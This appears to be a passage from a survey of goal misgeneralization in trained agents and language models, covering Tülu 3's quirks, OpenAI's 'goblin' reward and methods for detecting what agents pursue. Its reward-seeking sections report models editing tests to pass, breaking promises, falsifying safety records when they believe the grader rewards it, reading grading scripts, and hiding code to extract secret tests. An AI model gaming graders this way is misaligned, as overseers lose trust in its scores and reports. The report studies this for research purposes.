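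Unintended cues can also distort test scores. One of the mathematics datasets used to train Tülu 3 often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 percent of the dataset's answers use a Python package for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes makes up the output. When researchers added LaTeX to ordinary test questions without changing their meaning, the model used the package 50 percent more often and its accuracy fell. The effect persisted after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

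In another test, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70 percent shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14 percent. Qwen2-7B, a model trained on different data, hardly changed, so the new style had not simply made the questions harder.

All three sizes of Tülu 3, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, learned the unintended links that the researchers measured. The three models were trained on the same examples, and the smallest was the most consistently affected. Later stages of training strengthened some links and weakened others, with no clear pattern.

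### "I hope it is correct"

Two teams traced a harmless quirk of Tülu 3, which ends its solutions to some mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found it by searching the training data for odd correlations, without starting from a known behaviour.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. People or other models can label each feature by the text that activates it. Jiang and colleagues ran 10,000 of Tülu 3's training examples through a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded which of about 61,000 labelled features each text activated. They looked for pairs of features that had unrelated labels but occurred together much more often than by chance. Prompts with the features "math",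 "list" and "LaTeX" were correlated with answers containing "hope". A language model they asked to find correlations in the same data did not find this one.

They then wrote new prompts to find out what Tülu 3 had learned. It used the phrase when a problem had several parts and involved a character, and to some extent in coding questions. A version of Llama 3.1 without Tülu 3's post-training never used it. The phrase came from a formatting instruction that Ai2 had given the model that wrote the training examples, though it is unclear whether Ai2 meant Tülu 3 to learn it.

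Murray and colleagues found the same link in more than 100,000 training examples. The phrase followed 93 percent of the problems with parts numbered 1 and 2. When they removed the phrase from the training answers, the resulting model never used it, which is good evidence that the data caused the behavior.

### A reward for goblins

Rewards can create such habits too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins frequently. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent. OpenAI later noticed that the word was concentrated in answers written in an optional "Nerdy" personality. This personality accounted for 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

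The reward used to train the Nerdy personality favoured answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked. OpenAI applied this faulty reward only when the prompt asked for that personality, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. OpenAI suggests that reusing the models' answers as training examples then spread these words further. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 did.

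OpenAI could compare rewards and training samples directly, which outsiders can't do for its models or for Haiku's trouble with sums. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company does not report testing it by retraining a model without the reward.

### The grader as part of the setup

The process that scores a model's answers is also part of the training setup. In reinforcement learning, this *grader* may be a set of software tests or another language model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may score the model in training or in a test, or monitor it in use. A high reward alone does not make a model reward-seeking. For example, the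 boat that circled the lagoon in CoastRunners was not reward-seeking, because it did not represent how its score was produced.

It is debatable whether a grader is an incidental feature. Unlike the lamp, which had no influence on the cleaning robot's points, a grader's judgement determines the reward, so a reward-seeking model has in a sense learned the true cause of its success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, nevertheless lists the reward process as a proxy, alongside the right-hand end of a CoinRun level and the hospital that took an X-ray. This seems reasonable, because designers want good work and use the grader only to measure it. But while a grader is present, reward-seeking isn't goal misgeneralization by Langosco and colleagues' test, because the model still scores highly. The difference between seeking reward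 and aiming to do good work appears when nobody is grading, or when the model believes nobody is.

Training on cases where an incidental feature and the intended goal call for different behavior can discourage reliance on most such features, but it is much harder to discourage reliance on the grader. A reward-seeking model gets as much reward as one with the intended goal when the grader judges correctly, and more when the grader makes a mistake. As Højmark and colleagues point out, training can't penalize a model for following the grader if the model predicts the grader correctly. Using several graders might discourage reliance on any one grader's quirks, but a model could still learn to identify which grader it faced.

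### Contrasting documents

Højmark and colleagues measure reward-seeking by changing what a model believes about the grader and observing whether its behaviour follows. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't work well, because capable models may recognize a test and do what they think the tester wants. The researchers instead fine-tune the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that present the preference as fact. These documents never show a model acting on the preference, so the model being trained has no behaviour to copy.

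The first attempts described only one party's preference, and failed. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

The researchers therefore describe two parties with opposite preferences and train two copies of the model. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The second copy's documents reverse the preferences. The measure is

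grader gap = rate of comprehensions in the first copy − rate of comprehensions in the second copy

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90 percent of its answers and the second in 20 percent. The gap is then 70 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the leadership would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap of zero.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The researchers attribute this to weak training, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

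They then tested four *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in training, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks and three points of style. It changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority.

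A second experiment tested the model's honesty by giving it a coding task it could finish only with a tool it had just promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing barely changed how often the late checkpoint broke the promise, compared with before it was trained on any documents. It kept its word when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even against the leadership's supposed wishes. An honest answer from such a model is therefore weak evidence that it values honesty. In a task that tempted the model to falsify safety records, the gap was also large for the late checkpoint and small for the early one.

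Højmark and colleagues also tested two open models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average gap for the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention this kind of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit tests.

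Of the released models in these comparisons, the researchers measured only the original gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 without first training them to cheat or to please someone. The o3 checkpoints were never released and all come from one training run. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents extensively before the method worked, and because a model may fail to recall a planted belief during a task even if it can state the belief when asked.

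### Reflexes and pursuit

The results for Tülu 3 and the goblins show that models pick up unintended dependencies in ordinary development, and that these can remain in widely used products. They provide little evidence about goals. Nearly all of these tests examined a single answer, and Haiku doesn't obviously achieve anything by rejecting a sum and then confirming it. Tülu 3's rejection of real inventions looks like a narrow reflex. It became less common when any conversation preceded the question, even one made up of similar rejections.

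Reward-seeking is better evidence of a goal, because the late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour depending on which action it believed would be rewarded. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have persisted under both sets of documents. The o3 checkpoints also looked for and read grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some tests.

It is less clear how much of this remains after safety training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) compared how often the late checkpoint and the released o3 reasoned about grading or oversight that was not part of the scenario they were given. The rate fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent in the test with falsified records, barely changed in an impossible coding task (62.1 to 58.3 percent), and rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent in a test where a high score would block the model's release.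 Where the rate fell, the grader may have stopped influencing the model, or the model may merely have stopped mentioning it. In a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use, Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed such reasoning in about 0.03 percent of the model's turns.

The forum post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit" and argues that most of the annoying habits of released models are reflexes. For example, Claude Opus readily accepts that a user dislikes a habit but keeps doing it, which would be a poor strategy for pleasing the user or even a careless judge. In the comments, Schoen cites the experiments with contrasting documents as evidence that models do adapt to what they think the grader wants. The post's author accepts this, so they disagree mainly about how much of everyday behaviour it explains. Redwood Research's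 *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* takes a position between the two. It describes the misalignment of current models as "still somewhat incoherent" but increasingly like a motivation to score well.

Højmark and colleagues report the most purposeful case in a commercial model, which the evaluation group METR found. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. This was more than a reflex, because the model gathered information in one step to use in a later one. But it may have been pursuing a high score for its own sake, as a means to something else, or only as the way to complete this kind of task. Each of these would lead to different behaviour when the model's work was not being scored.

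## Methods for detecting what a trained agent pursues

How much a tester can learn about an agent's goal depends on her access to the agent. An outsider can only choose situations and watch what the agent does. Someone with a copy of the network can also read and change its internal activity. A developer can compare the network with an earlier version, or train the agent in a human-readable form.

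### Several proxies for one failure

The method that needs the least access to the agent is to change one feature and keep everything else the same, as Yang and colleagues did with paired prompts for tool use. This shows whether the behaviour depends on the feature, but it doesn't identify the goal, because different goals can produce the same dependence.

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in CoinRun and the agent ran past it, which was good evidence that it wasn't trying to reach the coin. But it might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, trying to get as far right as possible, or habitually pressing the right arrow and jumping over obstacles. To narrow this down, they made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could run through it.

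| Explanation | Prediction with the coin in a new place | Prediction with a permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the end wall | Runs past the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Get as far right as possible | Runs past the coin | Runs through the wall |
| Habit of pressing right | Runs past the coin | Runs through the wall |

The agent ran through the wall every time it reached it (n = 114), so the wall was not its destination. The other two explanations make the same predictions in both tests. A level where the only way to the right starts with a long detour to the left might distinguish between them.

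A tester who can read the network's other outputs has more evidence, but that evidence can mislead her. PPO, the algorithm that trained this agent, trains an *actor*, which chooses the actions, together with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to more reward according to the critic's estimates.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels influenced the estimate most. The end wall had at least as much influence as the coin, but the maps often didn't show clearly whether an object raised or lowered the estimate.

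In a typical level with a permeable wall, the critic's value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin had been in training, but the actor kept running past that point. A tester who looked only at the critic's estimates would have concluded that the agent was trying to reach the wall. The two parts could differ because the critic had never had to estimate the value of anything beyond the wall. After training, the actor chooses actions without using the critic, so the actor's behaviour is better evidence of what the agent pursues.

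In a behavioural test, a lack of ability can also look like a different goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, researchers gave the open model gpt-oss-20b a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. An agent that fails on a hard grid may still be trying to reach the right square, so the failure alone is poor evidence of a different goal.

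The researchers therefore also tested changes that left the difficulty the same. Mirroring, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly affect the model's performance. However, in grids with a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. It still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of attempts, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the model's attraction to the key.

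### Agents and devices

To decide whether behaviour is goal-directed at all, a tester can ask which kind of explanation predicts it better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate the answer. They call a system an *agent* if we describe it by the goal it pursues, and a *device* if we describe it by how it reacts to each input. For a recorded path τ, the probability that the system is an agent is

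P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Here p_agt(τ) is the average probability of the path over the candidate goals, weighted by each goal's prior probability, and p_dev(τ) is the same average over the candidate devices. The formula gives the two kinds of explanation equal prior probability.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. The candidate agents each headed for one balloon but sometimes made a wrong move. The candidate devices reacted only to what was directly in front of them (six possibilities) and to their own last move (four possibilities). A device assigns one of four moves to each of these 24 combinations, so there are 4^24 possible devices, or about 280 trillion. The researchers used a formula that depends only on how many times the triangle made each move in each combination, so they didn't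 have to check the devices one by one.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. The calculation also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because a device would probably not have reached it at all. When the triangle moved along the walls, the calculation strongly favoured a device. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts those movements better than a goal of avoiding walls does.

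The result depends on which explanations the tester includes. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned and went to another. When the candidate agents had to keep the same goal throughout, the device explanation won easily. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation won by an even larger margin.

Langosco and colleagues based their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this test. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward in the new environment and its paths there are, on average, more probable for an agent than for a device. They checked the definition on a 20 × 20 grid with four kinds of path. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better.

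| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The second row is the misdirected agent. Its path is about eight million times as probable for an agent as for a device (e^15.9, from the difference between 30 and 14.1). The third row is a capability failure, a policy that has memorized one route and moves at random until it crosses that route. The test clearly separates these two, although both miss the goal. It gives the misdirected agent and the robust one in the last row the same probability, so the definition also has to include the condition of low reward. The same calculation can estimate how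 probable each candidate goal is.

This checks the definition and is not a finding about trained networks. Langosco and colleagues generated the paths to match the four descriptions, and the candidate goals included every accessible square, so the right answer was always among the candidates.

The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. On the grid, a goal is a square, so there are at most a few hundred candidates, and a computer can easily find the best route to each. In CoinRun, the agent sees a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels, and a goal could concern any pattern in it. Nobody can list all those goals or say beforehand how plausible each one is. The tester also has to know how an agent with each goal would behave, and one way to find out is to train a new agent on that goal. Langosco and colleagues needed about 30 hours on a graphics processor for each training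 run, so even 400 candidate goals would take 12,000 hours. The list of devices also grows, because a table of reactions would need an entry for every possible picture.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) points out that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds, and describes attempts in more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that can use neural networks to represent the candidate goals, which may make it easier to scale up. The measure shows how far a system seems to be pursuing some goal, but identifying which goal takes further work.

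None of these calculations shows what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. It only reacts to the position on the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near this temperature" and "start heating when it is colder than this" are about equally simple.

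### Inside the maze network

Researchers with access to the network can look for the parts that direct the agent towards particular things. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze.

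Researchers first observed the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was not in the top right corner. They chose mazes in which the agent had to decide at some point between the route to the cheese and the route to that corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. In the rest, it either went to the corner or reached neither.

The researchers then used logistic regression to predict from three measurements whether the agent would reach the cheese. The measurements were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision point to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision point to the cheese. The predictions were right for 82.4 percent of new mazes. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right for 71.4 percent, so using the measurements removed more than a third of the errors.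 The agent's choices therefore depended partly on the maze.

The straight-line distance to the cheese still helped predict the agent's choice after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent that only compared route lengths should be indifferent to straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The network might instead be using straight-line distance as a rough estimate of the route's length.

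Next they looked inside. About halfway through the network there are 128 *channels*, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By looking at pictures of these grids, the researchers found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they copied activity from one maze to another:

1. Run the network on maze A and note its most likely move at the decision point.
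2. Run it on maze B and record the values in the 11 channels.
3. Run it on maze A again with the values from maze B in those channels, and see whether the move changes.

If the channels affect the agent only by encoding the cheese's location, the move should stay the same when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the most likely move changed in 11 percent of cases when the cheese was in the same place and in 40 percent when it was in a different place. The 40 percent figure would be below 100 percent even if the channels controlled the agent completely, since two cheese positions often call for the same next move. The 11 percent figure suggests that the channels also carry some other information.

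The researchers could also steer the agent by changing just one of the 32,768 values at this stage of the network. When they set a value in a channel that tracks the cheese to +5.5, the agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that value. This worked best for places near the usual route to the corner.

Mini and colleagues measured how well they could steer the agent by calculating the average probability (a geometric mean) that it would take each step on the direct path to the target. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they changed one channel and 0.695 when they changed all 11. Putting real cheese at the target steered the agent better than either change, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

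This is stronger evidence than behaviour alone, because the researchers predicted what each change would do before making it. But finding the channels was easier than it would be in most systems, because the network's internal grids resemble the maze and the researchers knew they were looking for cheese.

### One goal, several goals or a ranking

Mini and colleagues describe the network as having several goals that depend on context, and further experiments support this. They recorded the network's activity in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the agent was running. This made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. They found a similar difference for the corner, and adding it made the agent more likely to head there. Both changes still worked when applied together, as one would expect if the two tendencies were at least partly separate. However,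 adding the cheese difference did not make the agent seek cheese more often, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

Given these findings, it seems more accurate to say that the agent learned the intended goal, seeking cheese, together with a proxy, seeking the corner, than to say that it learned the wrong goal. It usually sought the cheese, but in some mazes it gave the proxy too much weight and went to the corner instead. Someone who tested it only with distant cheese would conclude that it had learned the wrong goal, while testing it with cheese nearby might reveal no problem. Retraining might only have to change the balance between two things the agent already pursues.

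Langosco and colleagues' formal definition can cover an agent that pursues the cheese in one maze and the corner in the next, because the test is whether each path looks goal-directed. Their verbal definition fits less well, because it refers to a single different reward that the agent appears to optimize.

An agent with several goals may still rank them fairly consistently, as Brown and Young's agents did with coloured shapes. We can then usually tell which of two objects it would go to, even though it has no single goal. Agents trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes went on to pursue more kinds of objects.

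However, Brown and Young calculated each preference from 100 random mazes. If distance affected their agents as it affected the cheese-seeking agent, averaging over mazes would have hidden the effect. An agent with a fixed ranking of cheese and corner would make the same choice in every maze, but Mini and colleagues found that the cheese-seeking agent's choice varied between mazes.

A fixed sequence of movements can't explain how the agent finds its way through varied mazes, but it is harder to rule out a looser habit, in which the sight of nearby cheese triggers an approach without the network comparing the cheese to anything else. To test this, researchers could block the route to the cheese partway and see whether the agent looked for another route or turned to the corner. Even then, they would have to make sure the new route didn't also change how near the cheese appeared.

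### A wrong goal or a wrong map

Internal activity can also help show whether an agent made a mistake because it misread its surroundings. The researchers who tested gpt-oss-20b on the grids trained a *probe*, a small separate network for predicting a particular fact from a model's internal activity. They used it to predict what was in each square from the model's activity just before it began reasoning about its move.

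The probe was right about roughly 70 percent of the squares. It recovered the walls poorly but placed the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. The researchers then calculated the best moves on this decoded map. Of the model's moves that were suboptimal on the real grid, an average of 57.9 percent were optimal on the decoded one. The model may therefore have been pursuing the right goal with an inaccurate map, like the cleaning robot that seeks dirt but mistakes light for it.

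The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves often bring an agent closer to its goal. The decoded map also fitted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did, with an average of 82.5 percent of moves optimal on the decoded map and about 87 percent on the real one. The researchers suggest that this is partly because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal, the decoded maps explained more of the moves than the real grid did, but allowing more positions also makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

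A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. To check whether gpt-oss-20b used the decoded map, the researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model's own position was different. Doing this in a single layer, at the positions that the probe had read, had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activity in all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The evidence that gpt-oss-20b acts on the decoded map is therefore mostly correlational. The maze network was much easier to steer than gpt-oss-20b.

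### Policies that people can read

Researchers can avoid some of this work by training a policy that is readable from the start, such as a *decision tree*, which chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) introduces SYMPOL, a method for training such trees directly by reinforcement learning.

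In one test, an agent had to get past lava to a goal square that was always in the top right corner, and the lava never moved. The agent solved the task every time, so its score gave no sign of a problem. But its decision tree showed that it had learned only to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected from the tree. Other kinds of policy failed in the same way, but the researchers could not have predicted this by looking at their weights.

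The researchers present this as goal misgeneralization, but it looks more like a habit, because the agent got stuck instead of going somewhere else. Its rule is much like that of the wall-following triangle, which Orseau and colleagues classed as a device using their calculation. The tree makes this unusually clear because it shows that nothing in the rule concerns the goal square.

In SYMPOL, the tree is the policy itself. A more common approach is to train an ordinary network and then fit a tree to its behaviour. In the same experiments, these fitted trees performed worse than the networks they were meant to explain, by 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations on average. The corresponding difference for SYMPOL was close to zero. A tester who reads a fitted tree may therefore be studying a different policy from the one the agent follows.

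However, trees are less capable in many tasks. Marton (2026) includes the same case study in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* and notes that trees are better suited to environments made up of distinct categories than to those that involve physics. In a spacecraft-landing task, the tree scored −57 on average, while an ordinary network scored 241. In the physical control tasks, the trees had about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to read. A policy that had to interpret camera images would probably need a far larger tree.

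Training a very small network can also help show what an agent pursues. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes a Pong player trained to use as few connections as possible. It could win with 21 points using only 37 parameters, and its structure revealed a flaw that came from the way the opponent moved. Researchers had already found this flaw in other Pong agents, so the experiment shows that the method can confirm a known problem.

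### Comparing a model before and after training

Large language models are too big to read in this way, but researchers can look at what a stage of training changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow subjects. Some had learned false facts about baking, for example, and others had learned to give risky financial advice.

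In one study, researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they calculated the average difference between the two models' internal activity. They interpreted this difference by converting it into the words it most resembles, and by adding an enlarged version of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered a question. With the second method, a model fine-tuned on false baking facts responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something like a baking manual.

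To measure how informative these results were, Minder and colleagues gave them to another language model and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. This investigating model could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general purpose for 91 percent of the models, compared with 39 percent for an investigating model that could send 50 prompts but had no information about internal differences. The relative gap was larger for details, which the first got mostly right for 30 percent of the models and the second for 1 percent.

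The method is attractive because the investigator doesn't need to know beforehand what the training was about. But it seems to work because the training was narrow. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. Removing the difference from the models' activity made them worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the difference was a form of overfitting.

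Broad training of the kind that turns a model into an assistant left little or no trace. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces, and when the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigating models could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning. This seriously limits the method's use for finding incidental features, because Dubiński and colleagues found that a model can behave badly in response to a cue even when most of its training examples are harmless, and such a mixture may leave few traces. The traces also reflect the subject of the training rather than what the model pursues. For example, a model that gives risky financial advice and a model that has learned to recognize such advice might both show traces of finance.

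### Knowing what to look for

Most of these methods work only if researchers have already made a good guess about what the agent pursues. The permeable wall was useful because Langosco and colleagues suspected that the agent might be heading for it. The agents-and-devices test can find a goal only if it is on the list of candidates. Mini and colleagues looked for channels that tracked cheese, and a probe detects only what its designers trained it to detect. The measure of reward-seeking requires researchers to decide in advance whose preferences to vary.

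Some methods depend less on guessing the cue in advance but have other requirements. The search tool SURF can discover the cue, but the user has to describe the unwanted behaviour. De Haan and colleagues' search over masks can identify a misleading input without a prior guess if the inputs are already separate and a reward or an expert is available. Reading a decision tree works only if a tree can perform the task. Comparing activity with the original model's requires access to that model and a narrow enough stage of training.

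A wrong guess about what an agent pursues can produce a clear but misleading result. For example, when an agent chose a yellow gem over a red line, it seemed to have a simple preference for colour over shape.

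## Does randomizing the environment prevent the problem?

In *environment randomization*, designers vary a feature at random so that it no longer predicts success. If the lamp had stood in a random place in every practice room, a cleaning robot that drove to the lamp would have scored almost nothing, and training would have pushed it towards another way of finding dirt. Roboticists call this technique domain randomization and often use it to prepare robots trained in simulators for the real world.

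Randomization only helps with the features that designers vary. CoinRun generated each level at random, with different platforms, obstacles and enemies, which made the agents skilful. But the coin was always at the right-hand end, so even ten times as many levels would have been consistent with both "move right" and "get the coin". Similarly, adding camera angles did not help the robot arms as long as each angle appeared with only one task.

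### How much randomization is enough

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which they placed the coin at random. They counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, separately from goal misgeneralization, in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and more randomization reduced it further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described the 2 percent result as preventing goal misgeneralization, which is stronger than the original claim that goal generalization "greatly improved".

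The share of levels in which the agent missed its reward by ignoring the coin was probably smaller still, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. If it ran into the coin in 59 percent of the levels with random placement, as the standard agent did in *CoinRun*, it missed its reward in only about 0.8 percent of the training levels.

In the maze, a little variation helped much less. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and trained agents with regions of different sizes. Agents trained with larger regions did better in fully random mazes, but agents still used location as a proxy unless the region was quite large. This is probably because heading for the corner still brings the agent close to the cheese, so an agent that goes there first and then looks around loses only a few steps. Varying a feature over a narrow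 range can therefore leave a coarser version of the proxy intact.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect of rare exceptions more systematically in three simple games on a 13 × 13 grid. In each, they mixed ordinary levels with distinguishing ones, where pursuing the proxy costs reward:

- *Cheese in the Corner.* The cheese is usually in the top left corner, and in distinguishing levels it is somewhere else.
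- *Cheese on a Dish.* The cheese usually lies on a dish, and in distinguishing levels the two are apart.
- *Keys and Chests.* Levels usually have three keys and ten chests, and distinguishing levels have ten keys and three chests.

With ordinary randomization, agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the levels were distinguishing in the first and third games, or about 1 percent in the second. The published settings imply that each agent in the corner game trained on about 1.6 million mazes, so more than 15,000 mazes with the cheese away from the corner were not enough to prevent this.

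One possible reason the thresholds differ is that pursuing the proxy loses the agent more reward in some games than in others. According to the theory, a proxy-seeking policy remains acceptable as long as its average loss is within the slack of the training process. In the dish game, touching the dish ends the episode, so an agent that goes there instead of to the cheese gets no reward. Collecting too many keys mostly delays opening the chests, so each distinguishing level discourages it less. This may explain the gap between those two games, but not the result in the corner game, where an agent that waits in the corner also gets no reward.

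Longer training also helps, as the theory predicts, because it reduces the slack. In the dish game, when 0.1 percent of the levels were distinguishing, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. But the returns diminished. With even fewer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary randomization helped less than 200 million steps of most of the adversarial methods described below.

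The threshold also depends on how heavily the proxy is represented in the agent's observations. In the dish game, each observation was a stack of grids, with one showing the cheese and six showing the dish. The researchers repeated the dish deliberately to produce a clearer failure. When only one grid showed the dish, agents were fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made ordinary randomization much less effective.

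A percentage that is safe in one system may therefore not be safe in another. In the experiment with needless searches, for example, one tag kept its effect until 30 percent of the tagged examples were of the other kind.

### An adversary that chooses the levels

If distinguishing levels are rare, designers can train on them more often, but they have to find them first. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding them by *regret*, the gap between a policy's result in a level and the best possible result there. A policy that pursues a proxy has high regret in levels where the proxy leads it away from the intended goal, so designers can find these levels without knowing what the proxy is.

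In *minimax regret* training, a part of the program called the adversary chooses the mix of levels on which the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy trains to reduce its regret on that mix. Suppose a lamp-seeking robot has a regret of 0.8 in the 1 percent of practice rooms where the lamp and the dirt are apart, and zero regret in the rest. Its average regret is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The adversary would choose only the rooms where the lamp and the dirt are apart, which would raise the robot's average regret to 0.8.

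| Robot | Average regret in training | Regret on the adversary's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks lamps | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Seeks dirt and misses 2 percent | 0.020 | 0.02 |

By average regret the lamp-seeking robot is better, and by worst-case regret it is far worse.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general guarantee. Suppose training finds a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. In use, that policy's average score then falls short of the best possible by at most ε, on any mix of the levels available to the adversary. The proof is short:

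1. If the policy can observe everything about the level, a single policy could in principle act ideally in all of them. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero.
2. The trained policy's worst-case regret is then at most ε.
3. The adversary could have chosen the mix of levels that the policy meets in use, so the policy's regret there is also at most ε.

When ε is 0.02, the theorem rules out the lamp-seeking robot if the adversary can choose the distinguishing rooms, however rare they are. Conversely, any policy that scores within ε of the best on every mix of levels is an acceptable solution under minimax regret training.

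The guarantee weakens if the adversary is imperfect. For example, if it finds a mix whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst, the policy may fall short by 0.07 instead of 0.02. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't see everything that matters. If two rooms look identical but require opposite actions, no policy can have zero regret in both, and the adversary may keep choosing that pair. Training then doesn't reward the agent for reducing its regret elsewhere below this unavoidable amount.

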